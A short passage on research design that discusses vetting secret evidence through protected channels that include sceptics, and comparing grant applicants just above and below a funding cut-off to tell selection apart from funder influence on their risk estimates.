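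Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting suggested handling secret evidence by publishing the general findings and sharing sensitive details through protected channels. This would be a useful test of a claim only if the people given access included sceptics, some of whom receive no money from the organisations making the claim.

Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one is probably the best way to separate selection from influence. Applicants close to the cut-off should be alike in ability and opinion, so the grant would be the main difference between them. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 people on each side, which might mean pooling several rounds of grants. A funder such as Coefficient Giving could ask every applicant for a risk estimate before deciding, then let an outside team follow up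 with both groups a few years later.
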